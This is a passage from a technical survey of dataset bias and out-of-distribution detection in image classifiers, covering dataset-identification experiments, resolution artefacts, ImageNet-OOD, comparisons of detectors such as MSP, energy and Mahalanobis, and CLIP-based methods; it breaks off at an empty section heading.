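Finally, datasets differ in how their images are stored. *Format-Controlled Multi-Scale JPEG Compression Response Analysis for Image-Level Forgery Screening* (2026) describes an extreme case, a collection of authentic and doctored photographs in which 60% of the doctored images are TIFF files and none of the authentic ones are. Checking for TIFF files would give an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Detection using only file type, file size and resolution reaches up to 92%.

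### Guessing the source

Torralba and Efros tested whether images carry a signature of their dataset, using a game they called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets, reduced them to simple descriptors such as thumbnails or edge directions, and trained a linear classifier to identify the source dataset. The best classifier was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for random guessing. Its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

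Some of these datasets showed whole scenes and others single objects, so subject matter explains part of the result. To reduce its influence, Torralba and Efros repeated the test using only cars cropped from five datasets. The classifier still identified the source of 61% of the cars, compared with 20% by chance. But these cars differed in more than low-level detail. Caltech-101 mostly showed them from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often blocked the view of cars in LabelMe.

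Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the dataset-naming game with much larger and more varied collections. They trained a modern network on a million images each from YFCC, DataComp and CC (a set of 12 million captioned web images). The network identified the source of 84.7% of held-out images, where chance is 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, with unlimited time to browse the training images, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

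Liu and He also tried all 20 combinations of three datasets from these three plus WIT, ImageNet and LAION. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%. It fell below 80% only for the four combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, where it ranged from 62.8% to 72.1%. Both datasets take their images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and used CLIP to filter them. A classifier that always recognised the third dataset but guessed between these two would score 66.7%, close to the actual results. A shared source and a similar filter therefore seem to remove most of the signature.

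*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new CIFAR-10 test set, collected by repeating the original process as closely as possible. Networks trained to tell the original test images from the new ones reached at most 53.1% accuracy, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They were trained on only 3,200 images, however, so they could have missed a weak difference between the two sets.

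#### Liu and He's controls

Liu and He tested whether the network had merely memorised images by randomly dividing YFCC into three artificial datasets. The network could memorise the group of each training image if there were few enough images, but it classified new images correctly only about 33% of the time, which is chance level. The real datasets must therefore differ in ways that carry over to new images, but this test can't determine whether those differences are in content or in low-level detail.

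In a second control, Liu and He damaged the training and test images in the same way to hide low-level traces. Accuracy was 80.2% with strong colour changes, 75.1% with heavy noise and 78.1% with strong blur. It fell to 68.4% when they reduced the images to CIFAR's 32×32 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than low-level signatures. The experiment shows that the network could still do the task without the cues that any one of these changes destroyed, but other low-level cues could have survived each change.

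### Which properties carry the signature

Zeng and colleagues reduced each image in the same three collections to one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on each version. They used a shorter training run than Liu and He and reached 82.0% accuracy on ordinary images.

| What remains of the image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine detail (high frequencies) | 79.2 |
| Reconstruction by a variational autoencoder | 77.4 |
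| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Estimated depth of each pixel | 73.1 |
| Edges | 71.0 |
| Coarse structure (low frequencies) | 70.4 |
| Map of object and surface types | 69.8 |
| Generated caption, one paragraph | 66.1 |
| Generated caption, one sentence | 63.8 |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9 |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| Average colour | 48.5 |

The captions are the best evidence that subject matter helps identify an image's dataset. They contain no compression artefacts or traces of resizing, yet they were enough to identify the source about twice as often as chance. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp has many products on plain backgrounds.

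Low-level properties also help identify an image's dataset. A classifier given only an image's average colour reaches 48.5% accuracy, largely because YFCC images are darker. When Zeng and colleagues cut images into patches 16 pixels wide and shuffled them, accuracy barely fell, so the classifier hardly needs the overall layout of a scene.

Each version can reveal the same difference between datasets, so these percentages aren't separate shares of the signature. For example, a product on a white background differs from a landscape in its caption, edges, average colour and fine detail. A higher score for fine detail than for captions therefore doesn't prove that most of the signature is low-level.

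#### The dispute over resolution

Zeng and colleagues took the small loss from the autoencoder, 4.6 points, as a sign that low-level differences matter less than content. But an autoencoder's reconstruction of a blurry photograph is still blurry, and *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) argues that the classifiers mainly use cues of this kind. Networks usually receive images at a fixed size, such as 224×224 pixels, so a 100-pixel-wide image must be enlarged and loses sharpness, while a 640-pixel-wide image must be shrunk. Because typical image sizes differ between collections, traces of this resizing can reveal which one an image came from.

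Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to recognise whether a real image came from YFCC, CC or DataComp, then tested them on meaningless computer-generated textures. The networks assigned 75–83% of the 100×100 pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common. At 640×640, a common size in CC, they assigned only 23–26% to DataComp and 49–57% to CC. This is good evidence that resolution affects the networks' predictions, but it doesn't show how much they rely on resolution when an image has real content.

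Their next experiment shrank every image to 112×112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224×224, which makes the traces of resizing more alike. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, which is still about twice the chance level. Some of that drop may be due to the loss of genuine detail.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks on only the difference between each image and a copy that had been shrunk and then enlarged. Accuracy rose to 88–89%. These difference images consist of the fine detail that resizing removed, including parts of object outlines, although Saleknia and Sabokrou treat them as pure resizing artefacts.

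To measure differences in content alone, they grouped the images into three clusters using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. The clusters matched the three collections for 47% of images, which they describe as near chance. The same procedure recovered the classes of CIFAR-10 with 82% accuracy. They conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content.

That conclusion seems too strong. Clustering finds the most prominent groups in the data, such as people or landscapes, and these can appear in all three collections in different proportions. Zeng and colleagues' classifiers reached 64–66% accuracy from captions alone. Subject matter and resolution evidently both contribute, but the experiments so far don't reliably measure how much each does.

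### Detectors that have seen only one dataset

A dataset classifier learns from labelled examples of both sources, whereas most outlier detectors learn only from inliers. Every image used to train a CIFAR-10 classifier has the CIFAR-10 signature, so the signature as a whole can't help the classifier tell cats from trucks. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the network for responding to the signature or for ignoring it.

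Networks often preserve information about which dataset an image came from. Liu and He trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of a network that had learned, without labels, to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet images. The classifier identified whether images came from YFCC, CC or DataComp with 76.2% accuracy. The features were therefore informative about datasets the network had never seen, but the classifier needed labelled images from all three to learn which features to use.

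A classifier trained on both datasets can separate them much better than a detector fitted only to the inliers. Suppose that a network has 512 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 among inliers, and that the outliers differ only in one feature, whose mean is 5. The classifier can use that feature to reach an AUROC of Φ(5/√2), or over 99.9%. A Mahalanobis score fitted to the inliers adds up the squares of all the features with equal weight. The sum averages 512 for inliers and 537 for outliers, with a standard deviation of about 33 in both groups, so the AUROC is about 70%.

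If ten features shifted by the same amount, the outlier average would be 762, and the Mahalanobis score would also separate the groups almost perfectly. MSP and the energy score would not change if the last layer ignored the shifted features. The effect of a signature on a one-source detector therefore depends on how many features the signature shifts and how the detector combines them.

Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible fine detail, and tested whether different methods could tell the results from the originals. The content was the same in both groups. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on labelled examples gave 95.4% accuracy, a linear classifier on its fixed features gave 76.6%, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gave 65.3%. Clustering without labels gave 50.0%, which is chance level. An out-of-distribution detector measures distance from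 the inliers instead of looking for two clusters, so it might still detect the change.

Distances between features can depend on the camera. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They used fixed, pretrained networks to search for the other photograph of the same scene. They succeeded less often when the competing images came from the same type of camera as the query. One network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 85%, because some photographs of different scenes were closer to the query than its true match. A nearest-neighbour outlier detector relies on the same kind of distance, so it could react to a new camera without having seen any outliers in training.

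The size of this effect depends on the network. Ramos and colleagues compared 47 networks and found the strongest traces of processing, such as JPEG compression and sharpening, in vision-language models like CLIP. Self-supervised networks, which learn without labels or captions, generally had the weakest traces. Their training usually includes heavy cropping and colour changes, and Ramos and colleagues found that adding such changes to a vision-language model's training weakened the traces.

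Liu and He also trained six networks, each on a different collection, to recognise altered copies of the same image. Each network had its lowest average error on new images from its own collection. The network trained on DataComp had an error of 1.77 on DataComp and 1.80 on LAION, but 2.22 on YFCC. Training on one source can thus make images from other sources measurably less familiar to a network, though differences in content may account for much of this effect.

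### Detectors trained on a second dataset

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, trains a classifier to be unconfident on images from a second dataset. This puts the detector much closer to the position of a dataset classifier. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that, with K classes, the ideal network for this training gives class y the probability

p(i|x) · p(y|x, i) + (1 − p(i|x)) / K

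Here p(i|x) is the probability that image x comes from the inlier dataset and not from the training outliers, and p(y|x, i) is the ordinary class probability for inliers. A dataset classifier estimates p(i|x). With ten classes, if p(i|x) is 0.1, the confidence that an image is a truck falls from 95% to 18.5%. A strong enough dataset signature can therefore make an ordinary truck look like an outlier.

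The same paper tests how well recognising an image's source can detect outliers on its own. It trains a network to separate CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, a collection of about nine million varied photographs, here shrunk to 32×32 pixels. The table compares this dataset classifier with three outlier detectors. The last two detectors also use OpenImages in training, and the ideal version of the last one ranks images only by p(i|x). All figures are AUROCs in per cent.

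| Detector | OpenImages | SVHN | CelebA | Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 84.8 | 93.5 | 85.7 | 91.3 | 89.6 |
| Dataset classifier | 99.99 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 72.4 | 58.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| Energy, fine-tuned with outliers | 99.5 | 96.9 | 99.9 | 79.3 | 76.9 |

Like Tiny-ImageNet, OpenImages includes many images of CIFAR-10 classes, so the dataset classifier must have used differences other than class, such as framing or traces of resizing, to reach 99.99%. It also did well on SVHN and CelebA, which come from still other sources. But it did much worse than the ordinary classifier on Tiny Images and CIFAR-100, which share CIFAR-10's source. With CIFAR-100 as the inlier set, a dataset classifier trained in the same way detected CIFAR-10 at 50.1%, no better than chance, while the ordinary classifier reached 76.1%.

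Outlier exposure avoids this collapse because its score also includes the class probabilities. Its gains over the ordinary classifier still vary widely, from 14 points on CelebA and 5 on SVHN to about 1 on Tiny Images and 0.4 on CIFAR-100. Much of the benefit seems to have come from recognising images that do not share CIFAR-10's source. Similarity to CIFAR-10's classes could also explain the small gain on CIFAR-100, but it is a weaker explanation for Tiny Images, which covers a far wider range of subjects.

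For training outliers, *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* recommends a large and varied set of mostly natural images, and describes it as vital that no easily detected details set them apart from the inliers. OpenImages is large, varied and natural, but an AUROC of 99.99% suggests that such details do set it apart.

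## What classifier-based detectors respond to when class and appearance are separated

Testing whether a detector reacts to new classes or to new appearance requires images in which only one of the two changes. Researchers already had several datasets that show familiar classes with a changed appearance. ImageNet-C contains corrupted ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They lacked a clean set of images of new classes that look like the training photographs until Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD in 2023.

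### Building ImageNet-OOD

The classes of ImageNet-1K are a subset of those in ImageNet-21K, a larger collection whose labels come from WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree. ImageNet's makers gathered both in the same way, so images from the other ImageNet-21K classes should resemble ImageNet-1K in style, framing and quality. But many of these images also show ImageNet-1K classes.

Yang and colleagues first removed every ancestor and descendant of an ImageNet-1K class, because a picture labelled "frozen dessert" may show ice cream, which is a training class. They also removed everything under "organism", because WordNet sorts living things both by biology and by everyday category and doesn't always link the two. Pictures of herbivores include cattle, but WordNet does not list "herbivore" as an ancestor of "cattle".

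This left 5,074 candidates. Comparing each with 1,000 training classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so Yang and colleagues looked only at "sister" classes, which share a direct parent with a training class. The sisters of "microwave" are food processors, ice makers, hot plates, coffee makers and ovens. That left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs to compare. They rejected classes that people can't reliably tell apart in photographs, such as viola and violin, or aqualung and scuba diver. They also dropped classes that a network could treat as unusual members of a broader training category, like the cat in their dog-and-vehicle example.

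The selection took 20 hours, and a final check for mislabelled images took another six. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images of 637 classes, mostly tools, household objects, clothing and food. The published list still includes astronauts, nurses and onion plants, which all count as organisms in WordNet, so the rules were not applied perfectly.

### Restyled objects and a zoomed ostrich

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors, including MSP, energy and Mahalanobis. Of the other six, Max-Logit uses the largest logit, Max-Cosine uses only the angle between an image's features and a class's weights, and KNN uses the distance to nearby training images in feature space. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing a score, while ASH-B sets small activations to zero and all the others to one shared value. ViM measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions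 of variation in the training features, and uses this amount as the logit of an extra class.

Their first experiment compared restyled familiar objects with new classes at equal distances from the training data. They measured the distance from each ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD image to its nearest ImageNet-1K image, using a network trained without labels on a different collection. They split each dataset into 100 groups of images with similar distances, computed an AUROC for each group against ImageNet-1K, and fitted a line for each dataset:

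AUROC = α + β · distance

For the energy score, the 95% confidence interval for α was 85.0–87.4% on ImageNet-R and 75.5–77.9% on ImageNet-OOD. The intervals for ViM and ReAct also did not overlap, but those for MSP did. At similar distances, the three newer scores flagged a drawing of a familiar object more readily than a photograph of a new one.

This depends on the distance measure being fair. Networks trained without labels usually learn to ignore changes of colour, so a painting and a photograph at the same measured distance may not be equally unusual in appearance. Classifiers also often mislabel drawings, so a more basic objection is that a detector is right to flag an image that the classifier gets wrong.

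To address that objection, they also ran an analysis that counted only correctly classified images. They set each threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and measured the percentage of correctly classified images it also rejected.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Max-Logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| Energy | 19.3 | 67.4 | 61.2 |
| ReAct | 27.1 | 73.5 | 68.0 |
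| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.0 | 91.7 | 80.2 |
| KNN | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |

MSP rejects fewer of the restyled objects that the network recognises than any other detector does, but it still rejects more than 40% of them.

Yang and colleagues also tested a single photograph of an ostrich. A ResNet-50 recognised it with almost 100% confidence, and it ranked as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images on every score they tried. After they zoomed in, the network still predicted "ostrich" with 98% confidence, higher than for 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD images. But the photograph now ranked above only 83.7% of them on the energy score, 61.6% on ViM and 61.4% on ReAct. This is only one image, but it shows that a score can change a lot when the class and the prediction stay the same.

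### Detectors on untrained networks

An untrained network has learned no classes, so Yang and colleagues reasoned that a well-behaved detector should perform at chance on it, whatever the test images show. They ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights, using ImageNet-1K as the inlier set.

ImageNet-OOD stayed near 50% AUROC. Severely blurred ImageNet photographs scored above 50%, so the detectors tended to mark them as outliers. Severely noisy photographs scored below 50%, so they looked more like inliers than the clean photographs. ImageNet-R images also tended to look like inliers. The bias towards certain corruptions reappeared in two other convolutional architectures, DenseNet-121 and Wide ResNet-50, except with ViM on DenseNet-121.

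For scores computed from logits, a likely explanation is the size of the network's responses. Suppose that a filter's weights are independent, with mean 0 and variance σ². Its average squared response to a patch of pixel values x₁, …, xₙ is then

σ² (x₁² + … + xₙ²)

The sum of squares of the values 3, 1, 3, 1 is 20. Blurring them to 2, 2, 2, 2 lowers it to 16, while adding independent noise of variance 1 raises it to 24 on average. Later layers preserve this difference, so blurred images have smaller logits and noisy images have larger ones. MSP, Max-Logit and energy scores tend to be higher when the logits are larger, and detectors treat images with high scores as familiar. Many drawings have white backgrounds, which could increase the logits as noise does.

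The reasoning behind this check works less well for Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM. These compare a test image with the features of training images, so ImageNet-1K remains a meaningful reference even when the weights are random. Random features can also be informative, and *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models* (2022) cites work that used them to predict the classes of images. So a result away from chance isn't necessarily a malfunction. I think the most useful result is the chance-level one for ImageNet-OOD. The dataset seems to match ImageNet-1K in the simple properties that distinguish blurred and noisy images, as it was designed to.

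### The missing gain on ImageNet-OOD

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues averaged AUROCs over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. They compared ImageNet-OOD with OpenImage-O, a hand-checked outlier set drawn from OpenImages. The last two columns of the table also use ImageNet-OOD as the outliers, but replace the ordinary inliers with restyled images or sketches of familiar classes.

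| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
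| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's 4.3-point advantage on OpenImage-O disappears on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues report a largest improvement of 0.7 points on ImageNet-OOD, for Max-Logit, but their table lists Max-Cosine at 80.7%, a gain of 0.9.

Some older methods were also tested on a single ResNet-50. ODIN without its input perturbation beat MSP by 3.4 points on OpenImage-O and 1.2 on ImageNet-OOD, so its gain also shrank but didn't disappear.

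All the figures in the last two columns are below 50%, with MSP closest to chance. Every detector therefore tends to rank a drawing or sketch of a familiar class as more unusual than a photograph of an unfamiliar one.

Even the small gains on ImageNet-OOD have an odd source. If a network classifies a share a of the inliers correctly, its AUROC splits into two parts:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct inliers) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified inliers)

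MSP has an AUROC of 86.9% on inliers that the network classifies correctly and 54.7% on those it misclassifies, compared with 86.3% and 61.8% for Max-Logit. With an accuracy of 76%, the overall AUROCs are 79.2% for MSP and 80.4% for Max-Logit. Max-Logit's whole advantage comes from rating misclassified inliers as more familiar, since it does slightly worse on the correctly classified ones. This is correct for detecting new classes but unhelpful for catching the classifier's mistakes, a task on which MSP was the best of the nine detectors in every comparison.

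### How features carry low-level information

Training requires a classifier's features to separate the training classes, but constrains them in few other ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that using these features to detect outliers is therefore misspecified from the start. It also notes that MSP still tends to be among the best methods on newer benchmarks. Low-level information can affect a detector's score in several ways.

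One is the length of the feature vector. Leaving out a constant, the logit for class c is

‖h‖ · ‖w_c‖ · cos θ_c

where h is the feature vector, w_c holds the weights for the class and θ_c is the angle between them. Take a network with 1,000 classes and weights of length 1. The top class has a cosine of 0.5, and all the other logits are zero. If h has length 40, the top logit is 20, MSP is almost 100% and the energy score is 20. If a change of appearance shortens h to 21.6 without turning it, the top logit and the energy score fall to 10.8, but MSP only falls to 98%. MSP is nearly flat at high confidence, so it hides changes in length that the energy score and Max-Logit pick up. Something like this may have happened to the ostrich.

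Max-Cosine ignores the length of the feature vector, so comparing it with Max-Logit gives a rough idea of how much the length matters. Max-Cosine does 2.1 points worse than Max-Logit on OpenImage-O but 0.2 points better on ImageNet-OOD, as one would expect if the length mostly reflected differences between collections. However, Max-Cosine also does worse when the inliers come from ImageNet-R, so a new style must change the direction of the features as well.

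Information about texture can also reach the last layer. A ResNet averages each channel over the image before classifying it. On a 7×7 grid, a response of 1 at every position gives the same average as a response of 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere, so a repeated pattern can have as much influence as a distinct object. Yang and colleagues looked at the images that ViM rated as unusual and MSP as familiar, and found that many looked like textures. When they compared ASH-B with MSP in the same way, many of the images contained text. In both cases, they found that ImageNet-OOD's images looked more like ImageNet-1K's than OpenImage-O's did.

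The Gram score uses texture more directly. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, write a layer's responses as a matrix F with one row per channel and one column per position, and compute

G = F Fᵀ

Each entry of G is the product of two channels' responses, summed over all positions. Shuffling the positions would leave G unchanged, so G records which local patterns occur together but not how they are arranged. Programs that apply a painting's style to a photograph use the same matrix to represent texture. For each class, Sastry and Oore store the lowest and highest value of each entry among the training images, then add up how far a test image's entries fall outside these ranges. They repeat this for every layer and for versions of G that give more weight to strong responses.

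With a CIFAR-10 ResNet and a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers, the Gram score detected 99.6% of shrunken LSUN images, compared with 49.8% for MSP. Tack and colleagues found resizing noise in outlier sets of this kind. When Sastry and Oore used one block of layers at a time, the early blocks worked best on every pair of datasets they tried. They also report that the method does poorly at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, where the images look much more alike.

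However, activation statistics can sometimes be useful for detecting similar outliers. On *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images made for outlier detection, the Gram score reached 91.4% AUROC on the near outliers with a network that had no pretraining, while MSP reached 73.1%. On the most extreme outliers, they reached 99.99% and 57.5% respectively. If classes differ in texture, a texture statistic is legitimate evidence of a new class.

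Yang and colleagues computed all their feature-based scores on ImageNet-OOD from the layer just before the logits, so early layers can't explain the results. The low-level information must still be present in that late layer.

### Is the gain lost to collection or to class?

Yang and colleagues attribute the newer detectors' missing gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD to appearance. In their view, these detectors exploit differences in appearance between OpenImage-O and ImageNet, and ImageNet-OOD removes those differences. But the two outlier sets also contain different classes. ImageNet-OOD was built largely from sister classes, which are unusually close to the training classes. A detector that was better than MSP at recognising distant classes but no better at recognising close ones would show the same pattern of results.

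Experiments with CLIP-like models show that this can happen. The usual baseline for them, MCM, applies MSP to the similarities between an image and the names of the training classes. NegLabel adds a list of other names and scores the image by the share of its similarity that falls on the training classes:

s(x) = Σ a(x, training names) / [Σ a(x, training names) + Σ a(x, other names)]

Here a is the exponential of the scaled similarity between an image and a name. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists of other names with the same eight vision-language models. The table gives the mean FPR95 in per cent (lower is better).

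| Other names | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 44.9 | 65.7 |
| WordNet terms far from the training classes | 29.6 | 66.3 |
| Close relatives of the training classes, written by GPT-5.4 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Both lists | 35.3 | 53.6 |

Adding distant terms improves results by 15 points on OpenImage-O and not at all on ImageNet-OOD, just as ASH-B and ViM helped on one and not the other. With close relatives, the pattern reverses. Only the words change between rows, not the image features, so the choice of classes seems able to make a gain disappear even without differences in how the images were collected. The test isn't perfectly clean, because the distant terms might include words that match a style, such as "diagram".

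This doesn't show that ASH-B and ViM lost their advantage for the same reason. The restyled images and the ostrich are good evidence that such scores react to appearance, and that reaction probably played some part on OpenImage-O. I suspect both explanations are partly right, but we don't know how much of ASH-B's 5.8-point swing comes from collection. One could test this by collecting OpenImages photographs of the same 637 classes and seeing whether the gain returned.

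Rozumnyi and colleagues object that the images in ImageNet-OOD come from outside the ImageNet-1K pipeline, which could introduce a covariate shift, but they don't measure one. The near-chance result on untrained networks suggests that any such shift is small. A result with ImageNet-V2, an independently collected test set for the ImageNet-1K classes, also suggests this. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that most detectors that use the features of a vision transformer separate ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet with an AUROC of only 54–59%. They score in the same range on GenImage, another set close to ImageNet, but several feature-based detectors do much better on ImageNet-R. Detectors thus seem to react much more strongly to a change of style than to a careful re-collection.

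### Vision transformers and larger pretraining sets

Yang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight networks, most of them newer. Their outliers were mislabelled images from ImageNet-1K's validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. The table gives AUROCs for six of the eight networks.

| Network | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Best of 21 |
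|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 71.8 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.5 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 73.5 | 70.8 | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| EVA02-L | 74.4 | 68.9 | 83.3 | 84.2 |
| DINOv2-g | 75.7 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 77.5 |
| DINOv3-7B | 75.3 | 79.2 | 70.8 | 81.0 |

On the ResNet, the results are similar to those of Yang and colleagues. Even the best detector, chosen after seeing the results, gains only 2.4 points over MSP. On ViT-B/16, ConvNeXtV2-L and EVA02-L, however, the plain Mahalanobis score beats MSP by 6 to 9 points. A difference between datasets can't explain this, because both groups of images went through the same collection process. The claim that newer detectors barely help with new classes therefore doesn't extend to all networks.

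But those three networks had already trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, so they may have already seen some of the classes treated as new. The problem is worse for ImageNet-OOD, since all of its classes come from ImageNet-21K. EVA02-L's best AUROC there is 96.2%, compared with 85.6% for the ResNet. The two DINO networks learned their features without labels, but their best detectors still gained 1.8 and 5.7 points over MSP, so earlier exposure to the labels probably isn't the full explanation.

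Some of Mahalanobis's weakness on the ResNet comes from variation in the length of the feature vectors. When Rozumnyi and colleagues scaled all the vectors to the same length, its AUROC rose from 61.5% to 70.4%. Activation pruning transfers badly from the ResNet to ViT-B/16, where ASH-S, a variant of ASH-B, reached only 56.0%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also found that the best type of detector depends on the network. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on four smaller datasets and grouped the outlier sets by their distance from the inliers in CLIP's feature space. With convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near outliers, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the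 distance grew. With fine-tuned transformers, scores that measure the error in reconstructing the features mostly did best. CLIP distance depends on both class and appearance, so these results don't show which of the two favours the geometric scores.

Corrupted test images still cause trouble for newer methods. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee and colleagues averaged results over the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. Their own method, which adapts to the test images, came first, and ODIN, from 2017, came second. They suggest that information that helps a detector on clean images can become misaligned when the images are corrupted.

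### Detectors built on CLIP

CLIP-based detectors don't follow the pattern that Yang and colleagues found. Adaloglou and colleagues compared MCM with their own method, ClusterMine, which uses names picked from a dictionary to match the training images instead of the official class names. With a large CLIP model, ClusterMine's gain over MCM was larger on ImageNet-OOD, which was designed to remove differences in appearance, than on OpenImage-O. Its AUROC was 1.9 points higher than MCM's on ImageNet-OOD and 0.3 points higher on OpenImage-O. Its FPR95 was 9.1 points lower on ImageNet-OOD and 0.9 points lower on OpenImage-O.

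These detectors also perform much better with restyled inliers. ClusterMine's AUROC, averaged over six outlier sets, fell from 94.6% with ordinary ImageNet photographs as inliers to 90.8% with ImageNet-R and 88.9% with ImageNet-C. These figures aren't directly comparable with the convolutional networks' sub-50% results because the six sets include some easy ones, but the gap is very large. CLIP's training data probably included many drawings and toys, which would make such images less unusual for the model.

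Changed appearance still does some harm. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, split the ImageNet-1K classes into 500 familiar and 500 new ones, with close relatives such as dalmatian and Great Pyrenees on opposite sides. Although all the images came from one source, the best method, NegPrompt, still clearly outperformed MCM, with an AUROC of 81.0% compared with 74.3%. NegLabel, which had led MCM by 4.3 points on common outlier sets, was 2.2 points behind it on this split.

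Noda and colleagues then added restyled, corrupted and re-collected images to both groups, so a changed appearance no longer indicated whether an image was an inlier. A detector that ignored appearance would have lost little, except where the changes made objects harder to recognise. All nine methods got worse, with MCM falling to 68.8% and NegPrompt to 75.1%. The ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90), so the choice of classes affected these methods' ranking more than the added changes in appearance did.

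Further training on ImageNet photographs may make a CLIP-based detector more sensitive to style. Noda and colleagues report larger drops for methods that had learned from a few ImageNet images per class, but the difference was small (5.9 points on average against 5.3 for the others), and one of the two largest drops came from a method without such training. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, similarly found that a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features is sensitive to covariate shift, like an ordinary classifier. On texture photographs, which are far from what CLIP handles well, CLIP without further training was very poor at detecting new classes similar to the known ones, and a small ResNet-18 trained on textures did much better.

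## Sorting test images by content instead of by dataset

As Ahmed and Courville noted, Tiny-ImageNet includes several CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs, yet the usual benchmark counts every Tiny-ImageNet image as an outlier. Including familiar classes among the outliers rewards a detector for telling the two datasets apart, since it loses points for accepting a golden retriever as a dog and gains them for rejecting the same image because of resizing noise.

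Suppose that a share p of the outlier set shows training classes, and that a perfect judge of content ranks those images like ordinary inliers. It ranks every real outlier correctly and does no better than a coin toss on the rest, so

AUROC = (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2

If a fraction p of the outlier set shows familiar classes, the perfect judge's FPR95 is 0.95p, because a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers also accepts 95% of those familiar images. With p = 50%, the perfect judge gets an AUROC of 75% and an FPR95 of 47.5%. A detector can only get a higher AUROC by scoring images of familiar classes as more unusual when they come from the second dataset.

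### Relabelling Tiny-ImageNet

In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed sorting test images by what they show. Their benchmark, SC-OOD, keeps the usual datasets but counts images that show an inlier class as inliers. They first moved whole classes, for example adding tabby, Egyptian and Persian cats to CIFAR-10's cats and six breeds of dog to its dogs. They then searched the remaining classes for individual images that also show a CIFAR-10 class, such as a dog sitting in a bucket.

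With CIFAR-10 as the inlier set, sorting by content reclassified 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny-ImageNet test images, 1,305 of the 36,500 Places365 images and two LSUN images as inliers. All SVHN, Textures and CIFAR-100 images remained outliers. The overlap is larger when CIFAR-100 is the inlier set, with about a quarter of Tiny-ImageNet and a quarter of LSUN reclassified.

On CIFAR-10 against Tiny-ImageNet, sorting the test images by content raised ODIN's FPR95 from 0.46% to 55.0% and lowered its AUROC from 99.8% to 88.8%. Yang and colleagues concluded that existing methods are extremely sensitive to low-level differences between data sources and ignore what the images show.

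#### How much relabelling could explain

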